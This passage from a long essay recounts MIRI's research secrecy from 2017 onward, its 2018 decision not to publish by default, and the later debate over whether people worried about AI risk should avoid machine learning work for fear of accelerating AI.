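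According to Taylor, many researchers had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She and others were told not to ask what their colleagues were working on, because even admitting to a secret project might reveal too much. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She disagreed with the leadership about timelines and security, and recalled a considerable effort to convince her that AGI was probably near and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract.

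She also recalled being discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that a real conversation about timelines in her circle would make AI come sooner. She doubted that AGI was near, so her estimate would presumably have been later than her colleagues'. On this view, even a sceptical forecast could have done harm if it provoked readers to explain which methods looked most promising. Taylor later published forecasting work that she considered similar, and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

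After she wrote a follow-up, Soares responded in a LessWrong discussion headed *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, after a notice about the site's voting system. He wrote that many of her claims in both the first essay and the follow-up seemed to him "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and that he had sensed a barrier to communication between them since the end of her time at MIRI. He gave detailed recollections only where she had cited him personally, and he was not sure that he had identified the right conversations. He also praised her research contributions.

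Others were harsher. One participant, who thought the two essays contained many misreadings and false memories, put the chance that any given summary by Taylor misrepresented the speaker at more than half. This person wanted her to write that somebody "said things which I interpreted to mean" something, instead of reporting her interpretation as what they had said. A member of MIRI's non-technical staff, who was not speaking for MIRI, criticized how Taylor had written the follow-up's summary, calling it vague and misleading. This staff member had not worked there at the same time as Taylor and so could not have witnessed the events.

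Taylor replied that nobody's memory is perfect after several years, and that she could report what people had said but not what they had meant. She recalled hearing one policy at a meeting as an instruction from above, but conceded that not everyone remembered it. She thought she must have understood something that way at the time, because she remembered arguing against it. It is unclear whether this policy was the rule about colleagues' projects.

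MIRI's own statements support her general picture, so it does not depend on her memory. In 2017 MIRI wrote that its timelines had shortened and that it was keeping exploratory research private partly to avoid hastening AGI. In 2018 it confirmed that it had disclosed less and less since early 2017. The dispute is mainly about what particular people said to her and what they meant.

The rule against asking and the advice against the forecast have weaker support, because Taylor is the only source for both and no document from 2017 confirms either. The rule would be a natural extension of the secrecy MIRI had announced, since refusing to answer a question about a project reveals that there is something to hide. The advice is harder to reconcile with what MIRI was doing in public. That same spring it had published its own rough view of the chance of AGI by 2035, so it cannot have banned all discussion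 of timelines. Someone there might still have objected to a longer post that would start an argument, and Taylor's critics did not rule this out.

### Conversation or experiments?

Taylor said that because of the secrecy she could not ask colleagues about their work, felt unable to speak freely about AI in general, and did not write her forecast. She did not describe wanting to train a network and being told that the result would be too dangerous. Her research at MIRI was mathematical, and she had enjoyed it as a rigorous extension of the abstract conversations that drew her there. The fear of speeding up AI was real, and MIRI stated it at the time, but it applied to telling people about research, in papers or in the office.

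The timing also limits how much the fear can explain. MIRI did not begin its machine learning programme until 2016, four years after a neural network won ImageNet, and the secrecy it announced in 2017 cannot have caused that delay. A less formal reluctance might have caused it, but in 2016 MIRI was publishing its machine learning problems and inviting outsiders to work on them.

It is harder to say what the programme would have produced if MIRI had stayed open about its research. Taylor and her team had proposed a few experiments and might have run them with another year or two. Her disagreement with MIRI over timelines and security may have hastened her departure, in which case fear of speeding up AI indirectly helped to end the programme. That is a guess. MIRI's explanation was that the problems had proved hard to make progress on, and Soares's low scores from before Taylor left are consistent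 with it.

MIRI may have run more experiments in secret than it ever had in public, since it was hiring people to run them, but outsiders could not learn from the secret ones. In the discussion of her follow-up, Taylor wrote that MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since 2017, and that she did not believe its private research was as good as its earlier public work. She admitted that disillusionment might have led her to exaggerate the change. One reader who disagreed with much of what she wrote shared her sense that MIRI had lost something important around 2017. A rule against asking about projects inside MIRI could also have slowed the experiments, because a researcher might spend weeks on an idea that a colleague had already found not to work.

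## MIRI's 2018 decision not to publish by default

In a blog post on 22 November 2018, MIRI told its supporters that it would stop publishing most of its research (Soares, 2018). Under the new policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", results would stay inside the organization unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because MIRI expected a particular benefit to safety. MIRI had kept its exploratory work private since 2017, but the new policy covered most of what its researchers found, on old subjects as well as new ones.

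### The reasons

Soares briefly gave five reasons. Three of them did not depend on publication being dangerous: MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction, it doubted that many outsiders would benefit from its half-formed ideas, and it expected its researchers to make faster progress if they did not have to explain their work and defend their intuitions to a wide audience.

The other two reasons concerned AI capabilities. MIRI thought it reasonable to worry that its insights might help people build more powerful AI, and its researchers had found that they thought more freely when they could set this worry aside. Even if a fear turned out to be silly, it helped that researchers could examine it before an idea left MIRI rather than before mentioning the idea to a colleague. So MIRI chose secrecy partly for fear of speeding up AI, but it also expected secrecy to speed up its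 own work.

MIRI hoped to achieve what Soares called "deconfusion", getting to the point where people can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. As a ten-year-old, he had been confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. If infinity were an ordinary number, subtracting it would leave eight equal to zero. Mathematicians have found concepts that resolve the puzzle, and anyone can now learn them. Soares thought people were still confused in this way about what it means for an AI to "optimize" something, or for its builders to "aim" it at a task.

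Soares compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who made many discoveries about electricity and magnetism but could express them only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed these into a few equations, and most scientists lost little by waiting for the equations. MIRI likewise saw no urgency in sharing its notes before it could state its ideas clearly. But by Soares's own account, Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday, so if Faraday had kept his notebooks private, somebody else would have had to start again.

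### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Whether publishing such ideas would speed up AI depends on what they turn out to be. Soares explained this with two examples from mathematics.

Computers round off many numbers, and the errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number instead of a single value. If x lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The bounds guarantee that the error is no larger than assumed, but they do not make the calculation faster. Discovering interval arithmetic therefore makes computing more reliable without helping anyone train a bigger neural network. Soares thought that if MIRI's discoveries were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

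His other example was probability theory. It cannot recognize a cat in a photograph, and a programmer today can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. Yet probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, Soares thought it much less clear that publishing them would do good.

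He did not think MIRI could tell in advance which kind it would find, so he favoured long delays before releasing anything. This argument is hard to test because it applies to almost any deep idea about reasoning, and an idea that has done no harm after five years may still do some after twenty. The fear could therefore extend to very abstract work. Anna Salamon, by then a member of MIRI's board, recalled in a passage that Soares quoted that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Salamon said it involved no practical engineering at all, and Soares acknowledged that machine learning researchers were not using it.

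The danger also depended on AGI being some way off. Soares accepted that if deep learning was already close to AGI in 2018, nobody would have time to turn MIRI's abstract ideas into a new kind of AI, and publishing them would be fairly safe. But people at MIRI disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. In 2017 MIRI had become more secretive just as its senior staff came to expect AGI sooner. By Soares's reasoning a year later, shorter timelines made publishing this sort of research less dangerous.

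### Censoring one's own thoughts

Soares also argued that the prospect of publication had been keeping MIRI's researchers from having ideas. Many of them, he wrote, flinched away from an insight if they had not worked out how it might affect capabilities, and they usually had not, because it takes a lot of effort to guess where an idea will lead in five or ten years. A researcher who wants only ideas that are safe to share with everybody has to ignore even those that are only probably safe, and Soares thought these might include most of the deep ones.

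His evidence was what researchers, including himself, said about their own experience. MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would get out except, perhaps, after a long and irritating approval process. The researchers said they thought more freely there and their brainstorming went further.

These reports are some evidence, since nobody else can observe a person flinching from a thought. But Soares did not describe any idea that a researcher had suppressed or that a closed room had produced, and the new policy would have made it hard for him to do so. A closed room also removes other worries. In the same post, he observed that people spend a surprising amount of effort imagining how their research will look to others. Researchers who no longer had to do this would feel freer even if they had never feared speeding up AI. Retreats are also stimulating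 for ordinary reasons. MIRI (2020) later attributed much of their energy to novelty and to the fact that they soon end, although it suspected that something else also contributed.

If Soares was right, the fear of speeding up AI had kept his colleagues from even thinking about some ideas, which is an extreme form of deliberate avoidance. Secrecy was supposed to fix this. When Bensinger (2018) shared the post on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, David Manheim replied that biosecurity has a similar problem, because talking publicly about how to prevent an attack may give somebody the idea for one. He agreed that keeping what one thinks about separate from what one discusses has a real downside. However, Soares was describing abstract ideas about reasoning, and he did not mention anyone who had wanted to train a neural network and had held back.

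### What MIRI was keeping private

The private research centred on programming projects that MIRI had begun in 2017. Its researchers were writing software to test their intuitions and building tools to run these tests quickly. Soares would not give technical details, but he described three broad aims.

MIRI's most ambitious aim was to find a new foundation for optimization as an alternative to gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks. In gradient descent, a computer measures how wrong a network's answers are, changes each of the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting network may work very well without anybody understanding how. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand and direct. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent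 without returning to the hand-written rules of older AI, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet tried to reproduce in software.

MIRI's researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that checks, before a program runs, whether each part will receive the right kind of data. Haskell suits people who like to reason about programs mathematically, and few engineers would choose it for training large neural networks. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported hiring three researchers that year, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer.

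Soares wrote that MIRI's methods were not going to sort pictures of cats any time soon, and that most outsiders would probably find the work of only academic interest. Charlie Steiner, another reader on LessWrong, doubted that the main aim was achievable. He argued that any system that can recognize cats has to be very complicated, and that changing the type of model will not prevent that.

If MIRI had succeeded, though, secrecy would have made sense. A general optimization method that rivalled gradient descent could have been useful to anybody building AI, and it seems unlikely that many others were about to discover it.

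It is much harder to argue that the fear kept MIRI from experimenting on neural networks. Soares wrote that MIRI was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks". It had also decided against trying to make current systems more robust (less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions). Soares thought that even great progress on robustness would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align. MIRI neglected such experiments because it did not think they would teach it what it needed to know. Without any worry about capabilities, it would presumably have published more of its Haskell work but still have run few experiments on neural networks.

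MIRI did not discourage other people from studying machine learning, either. In 2018 it received $150,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help technically skilled people spend three to six months retraining for alignment research. MIRI made two grants that year, and someone who managed the scheme said the grants paid for people to study machine learning.

### The costs MIRI accepted

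Soares listed several ways the policy would make MIRI's work harder. Recruiting would suffer, because publishing and collaborating on research help an organization find out who works well with it. Researchers elsewhere could not build on MIRI's insights, and visitors and distant colleagues could give it less feedback. Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relations with people outside MIRI.

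MIRI planned to offset some of the recruiting problem with workshops and internships. Soares was not very worried about depriving outside researchers of insights, since he thought few of them were getting much out of MIRI's work. He admitted that the policy would hurt collaboration with the few who shared MIRI's interests, which he considered a real loss. He expected MIRI to bear the remaining drawbacks more or less in full.

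Years earlier, these drawbacks had kept MIRI from applying the policy to most of its research. The main change by 2018 was that they mattered less, because MIRI had more money and no longer considered outreach its particular strength. Its fear of advancing AI capabilities was older than the policy, and Soares did not claim that anyone had recently made a dangerous discovery.

### Reactions

The following week, Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* that MIRI was the first prominent organization in the field to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought it useful that somebody had done this, if only because the community would learn the consequences. OpenAI had already stated in its charter that it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, though Clark said it was still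 at an early stage of doing so. However, MIRI's policy was hard for outsiders to assess as a test of secrecy, because they could not see the research whose progress they would have needed to judge.

The readers who responded to Bensinger were mostly sympathetic. Ben Pace thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building the alignment field, but a sensible one for an organization that cared only about research progress. Donald Hobson was concerned about newcomers. If AGI was still far off, he argued, many of the people who would make the important discoveries were not yet researchers, and someone who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now. He suggested that MIRI post even rough notes once it was confident they were safe.

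A doctoral student who wrote as TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI tries to do. He thought MIRI's policy might be beneficial, but expected to be frustrated if he spent years rediscovering things that MIRI already knew. John Maxwell pointed out that independent work on the same problem can have advantages. Maxwell had read that NASA sometimes asks three teams to write the same software separately, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. But NASA then runs all three programs and goes with the majority, whereas TurnTrout could not have compared his results with MIRI's.

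Donors had perhaps the most practical complaint. One, who published a detailed annual review of AI safety organizations, judged them mainly by their papers and found that MIRI had published almost nothing in 2018. He thought some safety research might need to be secret, and he did not want to push anyone into revealing something dangerous to get a grant. But he also saw that secrecy could hide failure or let researchers fool themselves into thinking they had exciting secrets. He had given to MIRI for many years but decided he could not do so in good faith that year. One solution he considered was for a few large donors to read the private work and vouch for it.

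MIRI's own figures illustrate his difficulty. Scott Garrabrant, who led its agent foundations research, had predicted MIRI's 2018 progress in each of five areas, on the same 1-to-5 scale Soares had used earlier. In three areas, the published results scored lower than he had predicted. But MIRI explained that it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant had expected, and that the scores were not a good guide to its overall progress. An outsider could not tell whether MIRI had had a disappointing year or a productive one whose results it had not published.

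The policy did not leave MIRI short of money. It raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12% less than the year before, and the number of new donors fell by 27%. But MIRI announced the policy only in late November, and 2017 had been an exceptional year because of large cryptocurrency gifts. MIRI reported that by December 2020 it had received about $6.4 million that year. Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million of this, more than two-thirds, compared with just over a quarter of the 2018 total. Secrecy may have contributed to MIRI's much greater dependence on one large funder, but Open Philanthropy's grants had also become much larger.

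### Hubinger's exemption

MIRI allowed at least one exception to the rule. Evan Hubinger joined about a year after the announcement, having just finished an internship at OpenAI. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, he wrote that his research would stay public by default and that MIRI had agreed this was a reasonable exception. He believed strongly in working with other safety researchers and the machine learning community, which required sharing results. He would still check each piece of work for possible harm before releasing it.

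Somebody who knew the policy well replied that it existed to help researchers, not to impose needless procedure on them. If everyone on a project thought the work should obviously be public, this person said, it should be. The same person warned that the machine learning field rewards publishing, so researchers may decide too quickly that something is obviously safe. On this view, the rule was meant to remove the pressure to publish while leaving the decision to the researchers.

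Hubinger worked on inner alignment, the problem of making sure that the goals a system learns in training are the ones its trainers intended. In 2020 he published an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of which relied on machine learning much like that of the time. His research was closer to mainstream machine learning than nearly anything else at MIRI, and it was public. MIRI seems to have worried less about connections with neural networks in general than about its own unconventional ideas, which nobody else was likely to publish. If it had considered every such connection dangerous, it would have had more reason to keep Hubinger's work secret than Garrabrant's mathematics.

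### "Largely failed"

In December 2019, MIRI called its progress on the new research steady but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in a MIRI update that the project he had been most excited about, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments. MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in 2020, about twice as much as in 2018.

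MIRI adopted the policy in case its research succeeded, so the fact that it ended up with nothing worth hiding is very little evidence that the secrecy was a mistake. If, to make up a number, the search had a one-in-ten chance in 2018 of producing a powerful new method, secrecy would have mattered mainly in that one case, and failure was the likely outcome whether or not the policy was wise. A success would not have settled the matter either, because people would still have had to find out whether the new method helped safety more than it helped everybody else.

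The failure would count against the policy if secrecy had helped cause it. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. More openness would have done little for a problem that was too hard. If the theory was wrong, an outside critic might have noticed sooner and saved MIRI a year or two. If MIRI had done the work badly, the loss of feedback and recruits that Soares had predicted in 2018 could well have contributed. Nobody outside MIRI can say which of these happened, because the research that would help answer the question is still mostly unpublished and no similar organization did the same work openly for comparison.

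### A later team that shared too little

A different project gives more specific evidence of the harm secrecy can do. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses a small team that worked at MIRI from September 2022. Bird Concept and Raemon, who used their LessWrong names, interviewed Kwa, who was on the team. The team started from Soares's concern that an AI's abilities might suddenly outgrow whatever had kept it safe, and went on to study idealized forms of goal-directed thinking. Soares mentored the team loosely, spending about four hours a day with them in one week out of six.

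Kwa thought the team had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). The fear was that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful for both capabilities and alignment. If the team talked to other alignment researchers, this way of thinking might spread among them and eventually reach OpenAI, where it would speed up AI. Kwa did not think the team had enough evidence for this.

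The team members needed Soares's approval to pass on ideas he had shared with them, but could use their own judgement about sharing their own ideas. Because the project's purpose was to absorb how Soares thought, they found it very hard to tell his ideas from theirs. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which ideas it had grown out of, so they were reluctant to share at all. Soares also kept most of his detailed views from the team because they were close to capabilities insights, and he thought the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of telling them.

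Kwa's team talked to Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher, only late in the project. Shlegeris found so many problems with the team's plans that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Kwa suggested that a team could work openly until it began to produce impressive results and only then become secretive, since a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once. One reader objected that information cannot be taken back once it is out. A member of the team answered that machine learning researchers do not act on everything they could in theory deduce from public information.

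The same discussion contains a rare attempt to quantify the fear. A member of the team guessed that the way of thinking had a 15% chance of being useful for capabilities. If it was useful, the chance of it spreading was perhaps 15% with caution and 50% if the team talked to many people without publishing. The combined risk was therefore about 2% in the first case and 7.5% in the second. The member stressed that every figure was very rough, and had earlier put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which would triple both risks. Even small risks could make a project harmful overall if the team had little chance of achieving anything. But the estimate leaves out how much talking to people like Shlegeris would have improved the team's chances.

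Soares disputed part of this account. He said his agreement about sharing was with Vivek Hebbar, another member of the team, and that the others owed discretion to Hebbar, not to him. He also thought it possible, but far from certain, that he had ideas that could speed up capabilities, and said that most ideas do not work. The team may have followed stricter rules than he intended, which is an easy mistake when people cannot freely discuss what they are keeping secret.

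None of this shows that the research of 2017 to 2020 failed for the same reason. Kwa blamed his team's poor results partly on its inexperience, partly on Soares's methods and partly on difficulty communicating with him. Bird Concept had heard earlier MIRI employees complain about having to build one component without knowing what it was for, and Kwa had heard similar things. Working that way would seriously handicap an engineer, but both accounts are secondhand.

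### From secrecy to publicity

By the start of 2024, MIRI had changed direction again. Under a new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough, and wanted governments to agree to halt work on AI smarter than humans. It would continue some technical research, but with less hope than before. Someone at MIRI added a note disagreeing and arguing that it should keep a strong focus on research and hire more people to do experiments.

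In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to persuade the wider field of anything. MIRI later wanted to explain its views to as many people as possible, including politicians. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and MIRI was encouraged by how many readers took him seriously. MIRI also published a poll in which most of its researchers gave their timelines, with a median of nine years until AGI. Taylor remembered MIRI's circle discouraging her in 2017 from publishing a forecast because it might make AI come sooner, but by 2024 MIRI was publicly using its own short timelines to argue for stopping AI.

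In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument to general readers and called for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

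## Researchers who kept out of machine learning careers

MIRI's secrecy applied to people who were already doing research, but the fear of speeding up AI could also have kept people from ever learning to train a neural network. A student worried about AI might consider a PhD in machine learning, which would take several years and teach them to run the kind of experiment that the safety field lacked. But doctoral students usually have to publish, and machine learning papers often describe how to make a system perform better, so a student who wanted to avoid capabilities research had a reason not to enroll.

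### First-hand accounts

The best first-hand evidence comes from David Krueger, who passed up ambitious capabilities projects and then saw other people do them. In *Project Proposal: Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* (August 2019), he also reported a near-consensus that safety researchers who use mainstream methods need not worry much about advancing capabilities, and that newcomers might even try to advance them to build their careers. Krueger mostly agreed. If he was right about the prevailing view, a student who asked around in 2019 would have been told that doing a PhD was fine.

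Krueger himself went into machine learning. In his profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, he wrote that he got into AI because he was worried about its possible effects on society, above all the risk to human survival. He took his doctorate at Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal, and became an assistant professor at Cambridge. His group there worked on aligning deep learning systems, and he supervised seven PhD students, according to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*. Fear of speeding up AI kept him from some projects, but he still trained other people to do experiments.

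Krueger was also willing to accept some speeding up of AI in return for influence. He suggested in 2019 that MIRI might benefit from a "hit publication" in machine learning, even if its ideas could advance capabilities. Few people in that field had heard of MIRI, and he thought their attitudes would be critical to getting good policies. He recalled that someone at MIRI had disagreed with him about this.

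Other accounts are weaker evidence. In a LessWrong discussion from before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, one participant remembered a prospective student who worried that a machine learning PhD would involve capabilities research. Somebody had replied that the student should at least make sure the research was unimportant. This account is secondhand, and the participant did not say whether the student enrolled. Jessica Taylor chose MIRI over Google, but she did not say that Google's research was dangerous, so her choice does not count as an example either.

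People who chose another subject may have left no record of why. But those who gave reasons mostly describe giving up a project or worrying about a job, which is a much smaller loss to the safety field than giving up a career.

### Learning first: the advice of 2018

Andrew Critch, who had worked on MIRI's machine learning programme, answered the student's question in detail in an email that was on LessWrong by May 2018. In *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* ("x-risk" means a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), he objected to the habit of telling people who care about safety to go into capabilities research. He feared that they would start pretending, to themselves or to others, that their work was relevant to safety, and he said explicitly that he was not afraid of their advancing AI a little.

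Critch compared people who merely worry about AI safety to environmentalists who study the roots of an obscure tree and tell themselves they are working on climate change. When he asked such people how their research would help, they said it seemed relevant somehow, or described a long chain of things that might lead to other things. He contrasted them with climate scientists who had estimated their chances of discovering a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the air. An AI company full of people who merely worry about safety would give everyone a false sense of security. Critch did mention one way such people could make the danger worse. If they wanted to be near the technology to keep it safe, they might found new companies in new places and intensify the race.

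This was advice about what to tell people in general. Critch advised individuals worried about AI differently, telling them to get into a good graduate school for AI research and learn by doing. He thought their early papers didn't need to contribute to safety, as long as writing them helped the students understand the subject. Students should start thinking about the social effects of their work only when they were ready to produce real advances. Critch therefore favoured the PhD and saw no need for beginners to worry about speeding up AI.

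One reader doubted that Critch could separate capabilities research from safety research so neatly. Engineers generally want systems that learn from fewer examples, so research on this looks like ordinary capabilities work. But a system meant to learn human values may also need to learn from few examples, because collecting a huge number would be slow and developers in a race might cut corners. The reader saw arguments on both sides and was unsure whether safety researchers should work on the problem. A student determined to avoid capabilities research would have to decide about many such topics before learning enough to judge them.

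### The harder line of 2023

Within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, several people in the field were giving sterner advice. In February 2023 the alignment company Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, arguing that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI should regard speeding up public progress towards AGI as obviously bad. Conjecture accepted that there might be exceptions, but thought they needed much stronger justification than people commonly assumed. It did not think it was enough that others would do the work anyway, the argument that had mostly persuaded Krueger.

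That spring, Nate Soares asked everyone deliberately pushing the frontier of AI capabilities to stop, in *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*. He called such work "highly anti-social" and thought it contributed significantly to the destruction of everything he loved. He believed humanity must build AGI eventually, so he was not asking for a permanent stop. When a reader asked about research that might both help alignment and shorten timelines, Soares answered that his request did not apply to people who do alignment work and occasionally, to their regret, advance capabilities.

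Soares also suggested that capabilities researchers instead work out how modern AI systems perform so well. He preferred that they do this with people in several organizations who had promised not to use the insights to advance capabilities before they understood the systems. This work is hands-on machine learning, or close to it, so a student who followed his advice exactly could still have learned to train and analyze neural networks, though perhaps without publishing everything.

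Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, warned that people who go into AI to help usually end up working mainly on capabilities. He called direct work on capabilities or their funding "maximally bad". He thought building products on existing language models was less bad, but worried that the more promising products would attract money for stronger models.

Someone looking for a job in AI safety asked under Soares's post which other jobs would advance AI capabilities. Safety jobs were scarce, especially outside the United States, and the obvious alternative was to join an AI company, learn there and move into safety later. The job-seeker understood that building OpenAI's next model would advance capabilities, but asked about designing OpenAI's website, joining a hedge fund that invests in AI, or doing unrelated engineering at Google. One person answered that applying existing AI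 was fine, but building websites or infrastructure for a company that was advancing capabilities was not. Mowshowitz would have been more doubtful about the applications. The job-seeker already intended to avoid capabilities work, so the fear was affecting their career choice, but the exchange ends before they make one.

Another reader, M. Y. Zuo, questioned whether the request would achieve anything, since people who advance capabilities would see themselves as regretful exceptions. Critch had feared something similar in 2018. Soares had accepted that some people would describe capabilities research as alignment work because they wanted to do it, but he pointed out that many others advance capabilities openly and see nothing wrong with it.

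This stricter advice cannot explain why safety researchers ran so few experiments before 2016. By the time Soares and Mowshowitz gave it, people had been running safety experiments on neural networks for at least six years. Even Critch's email, which encouraged students to enter machine learning, came after the period when experiments were scarce. The stricter advice may have kept some people out of the field after 2023, when there were far more experiments to join.

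### "I Would Have Solved Alignment"

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, posted on LessWrong on 20 October 2023, attacked the new advice. The writer thought that fear of speeding up AI was paralysing people who worked on alignment, and distinguished three ways of slowing AI down: governments can impose rules on everyone, leading companies can agree to pause, or worried individuals can refuse to take part. The essay is about the last, which the writer called individual withdrawal.

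People can withdraw from capabilities research, as Soares and Mowshowitz recommended. They can also withdraw from alignment research by keeping results secret, as MIRI did, or by avoiding topics that might advance capabilities. Finally, they can avoid anything connected with AI, including investing in it or writing apps that use it.

The author's main argument was that if everyone who worries about AI leaves capabilities research or never enters it, only people who do not worry will be left to build AI. Companies without worried staff will also hire fewer alignment researchers, when qualified applicants already outnumber the jobs. Researchers outside the companies have less computing power, less practical knowledge and less access to the newest systems, so their work will be worse. Even good work will be less likely to reach the engineers who could use it, because those engineers will not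 be interested in reading it.

Withdrawal would also make concerns about AI risk less credible. The author pointed out that people outside the alignment community just call "AI capabilities research" AI research. If worried people leave the field, the remaining experts will agree that there is no serious danger, and governments will listen to them. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety had published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and its list of signatories began with researchers famous for advancing the technology rather than with Yudkowsky.

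The author weighed these drawbacks against a delay in AI that would be only modest, since individuals who withdraw cannot stop AI while most of the field carries on. The author did not estimate the delay, leaving readers to judge it for themselves. The essay also offers much better evidence of what people advised than of what anyone did. It mentions young science enthusiasts who decide against a PhD in AI for fear of having to publish a paper, but identifies none.

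### Byrnes's reply and the argument about credibility

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, found the essay's tone annoying and thought it exaggerated how single-minded the community was. But he restated most of its points in milder form and accepted that the downsides were real. He doubted that alignment researchers need to work with the newest models, though he said this was controversial. He agreed that it would be much better for cautious people to build the first AGI, but experts disagreed strongly about whether that would be enough.

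Byrnes wanted people to decide case by case. Someone who joins OpenAI to promote safety should ask, after a while, what they are working on, whether it promotes safety as they had hoped, and whether colleagues are influencing their views in ways they would not endorse. An investor in AI companies should ask what would happen without the investment, and whether it has brought any influence. A student could ask similar questions about a thesis topic, which would be more useful than asking whether machine learning as a whole is acceptable.

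Byrnes also thought the essay had missed a kind of idea that is easy to withhold, one that anyone building AGI must eventually discover if it is correct. A researcher can keep such an idea private, go on thinking about its consequences for safety, and discuss them openly once somebody else has published it. Byrnes said he did this all the time. He found deciding what to publish stressful and never knew whether he had been right, but he preferred it to a blanket rule.

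The essay's author answered that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines and asked only how to make AI less risky. The author thought fear makes people doubt uncertain benefits but readily believe in uncertain harms. Byrnes called it a really bad plan to believe that shorter timelines are harmful and then ignore them in every decision. Some actions speed up AI negligibly and bring a large benefit, while others speed it up a lot for little benefit, and people have to think about timelines to tell them apart. Byrnes had the stronger argument, because the author's claim that withdrawal does more harm than the delay does good is itself a comparison that requires some idea of how long the delay would be.

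Another reader disputed the point about credibility, arguing that the public is more likely to trust experts who do not work for AI companies, such as Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The reader thought the alignment field would look less trustworthy if most of its members were paid by companies building AGI. The author replied that Russell and Bengio had earned their reputations by publishing AI research, which students worried about AI risk were now being told not to do. New AI professors would therefore be less likely to care about the risk than those who had started when Russell did.

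The reader accepted that a researcher's reputation might matter in principle but expected it to take decades to build, and thought AGI would come sooner. The author thought it could take less than a decade, since OpenAI was founded in 2015 and raised the public profile of AI risk in 2022. But OpenAI is a company, and the author conceded that the best-known individual researchers had been in the field for several decades. The value of an eventual reputation to a student starting a PhD in 2023 therefore depended heavily on timelines, because someone who expected AGI by 2030 had little chance of becoming as prominent as Bengio first.

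### What a cautious student would lose

The LessWrong discussion about the prospective PhD student contains a more specific argument about skill. Soares had argued that some safety research has to happen in sequence, because each insight builds on the last, so adding people later cannot make up for lost years. If so, even small delays to AGI are valuable. One participant doubted that much alignment research could advance in sequence without progress in AI itself, and thought that a student who held back would lose a lot.

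While learning about deep learning, this participant often had ideas for improving it. When the participant tried them, they usually didn't work, had already been done, or showed that the problem was more complicated than it had seemed. A student too worried to test such ideas would understand AI less well and would tend to expect AGI too soon, because untested ideas all look promising. AGI would arrive at about the same time anyway, since one student's withdrawal makes almost no difference to the worldwide effort.

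Another person agreed that people should try out their ideas, even ones about capabilities, because a student who finds something important can keep it secret. But this person rejected the argument that one student hardly matters, because a single student probably won't bring a solution to alignment much closer either, so both effects being compared are very small. A student who has to publish to advance could learn by reproducing known results and testing how robust they are, while avoiding the few topics most likely to lead to AGI.

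The same person thought most machine learning PhDs make no lasting contribution to capabilities. Before the GPT models, for example, many researchers tuned small networks for single language tasks, and general models later made much of that work obsolete. If that is typical, a worried student who turned down a PhD in 2015 would probably not have delayed AI at all, but would have lost several years of practice. A reader of the 2023 essay similarly concluded that people early in their careers have the least reason to worry about speeding up capabilities and should become more careful as they advance. This amounts to the advice Critch gave in 2018.

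*AGI safety career advice*, another guide for newcomers, is blunter about the need for practical skill. It tells even students who prefer theory to work with neural networks regularly, learn to code, and assume that conceptual research is useless until it leads to code or a proof.

### More recent advice

Krueger's public position has hardened since 2019. In an interview with Morning Answer Chicago, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their more capable successors, insane and said no one should be doing it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, counts restraint in developing capabilities among three main requirements for building advanced AI safely. He works at Anthropic, so he evidently does not think this requires him to avoid working for an AI company.

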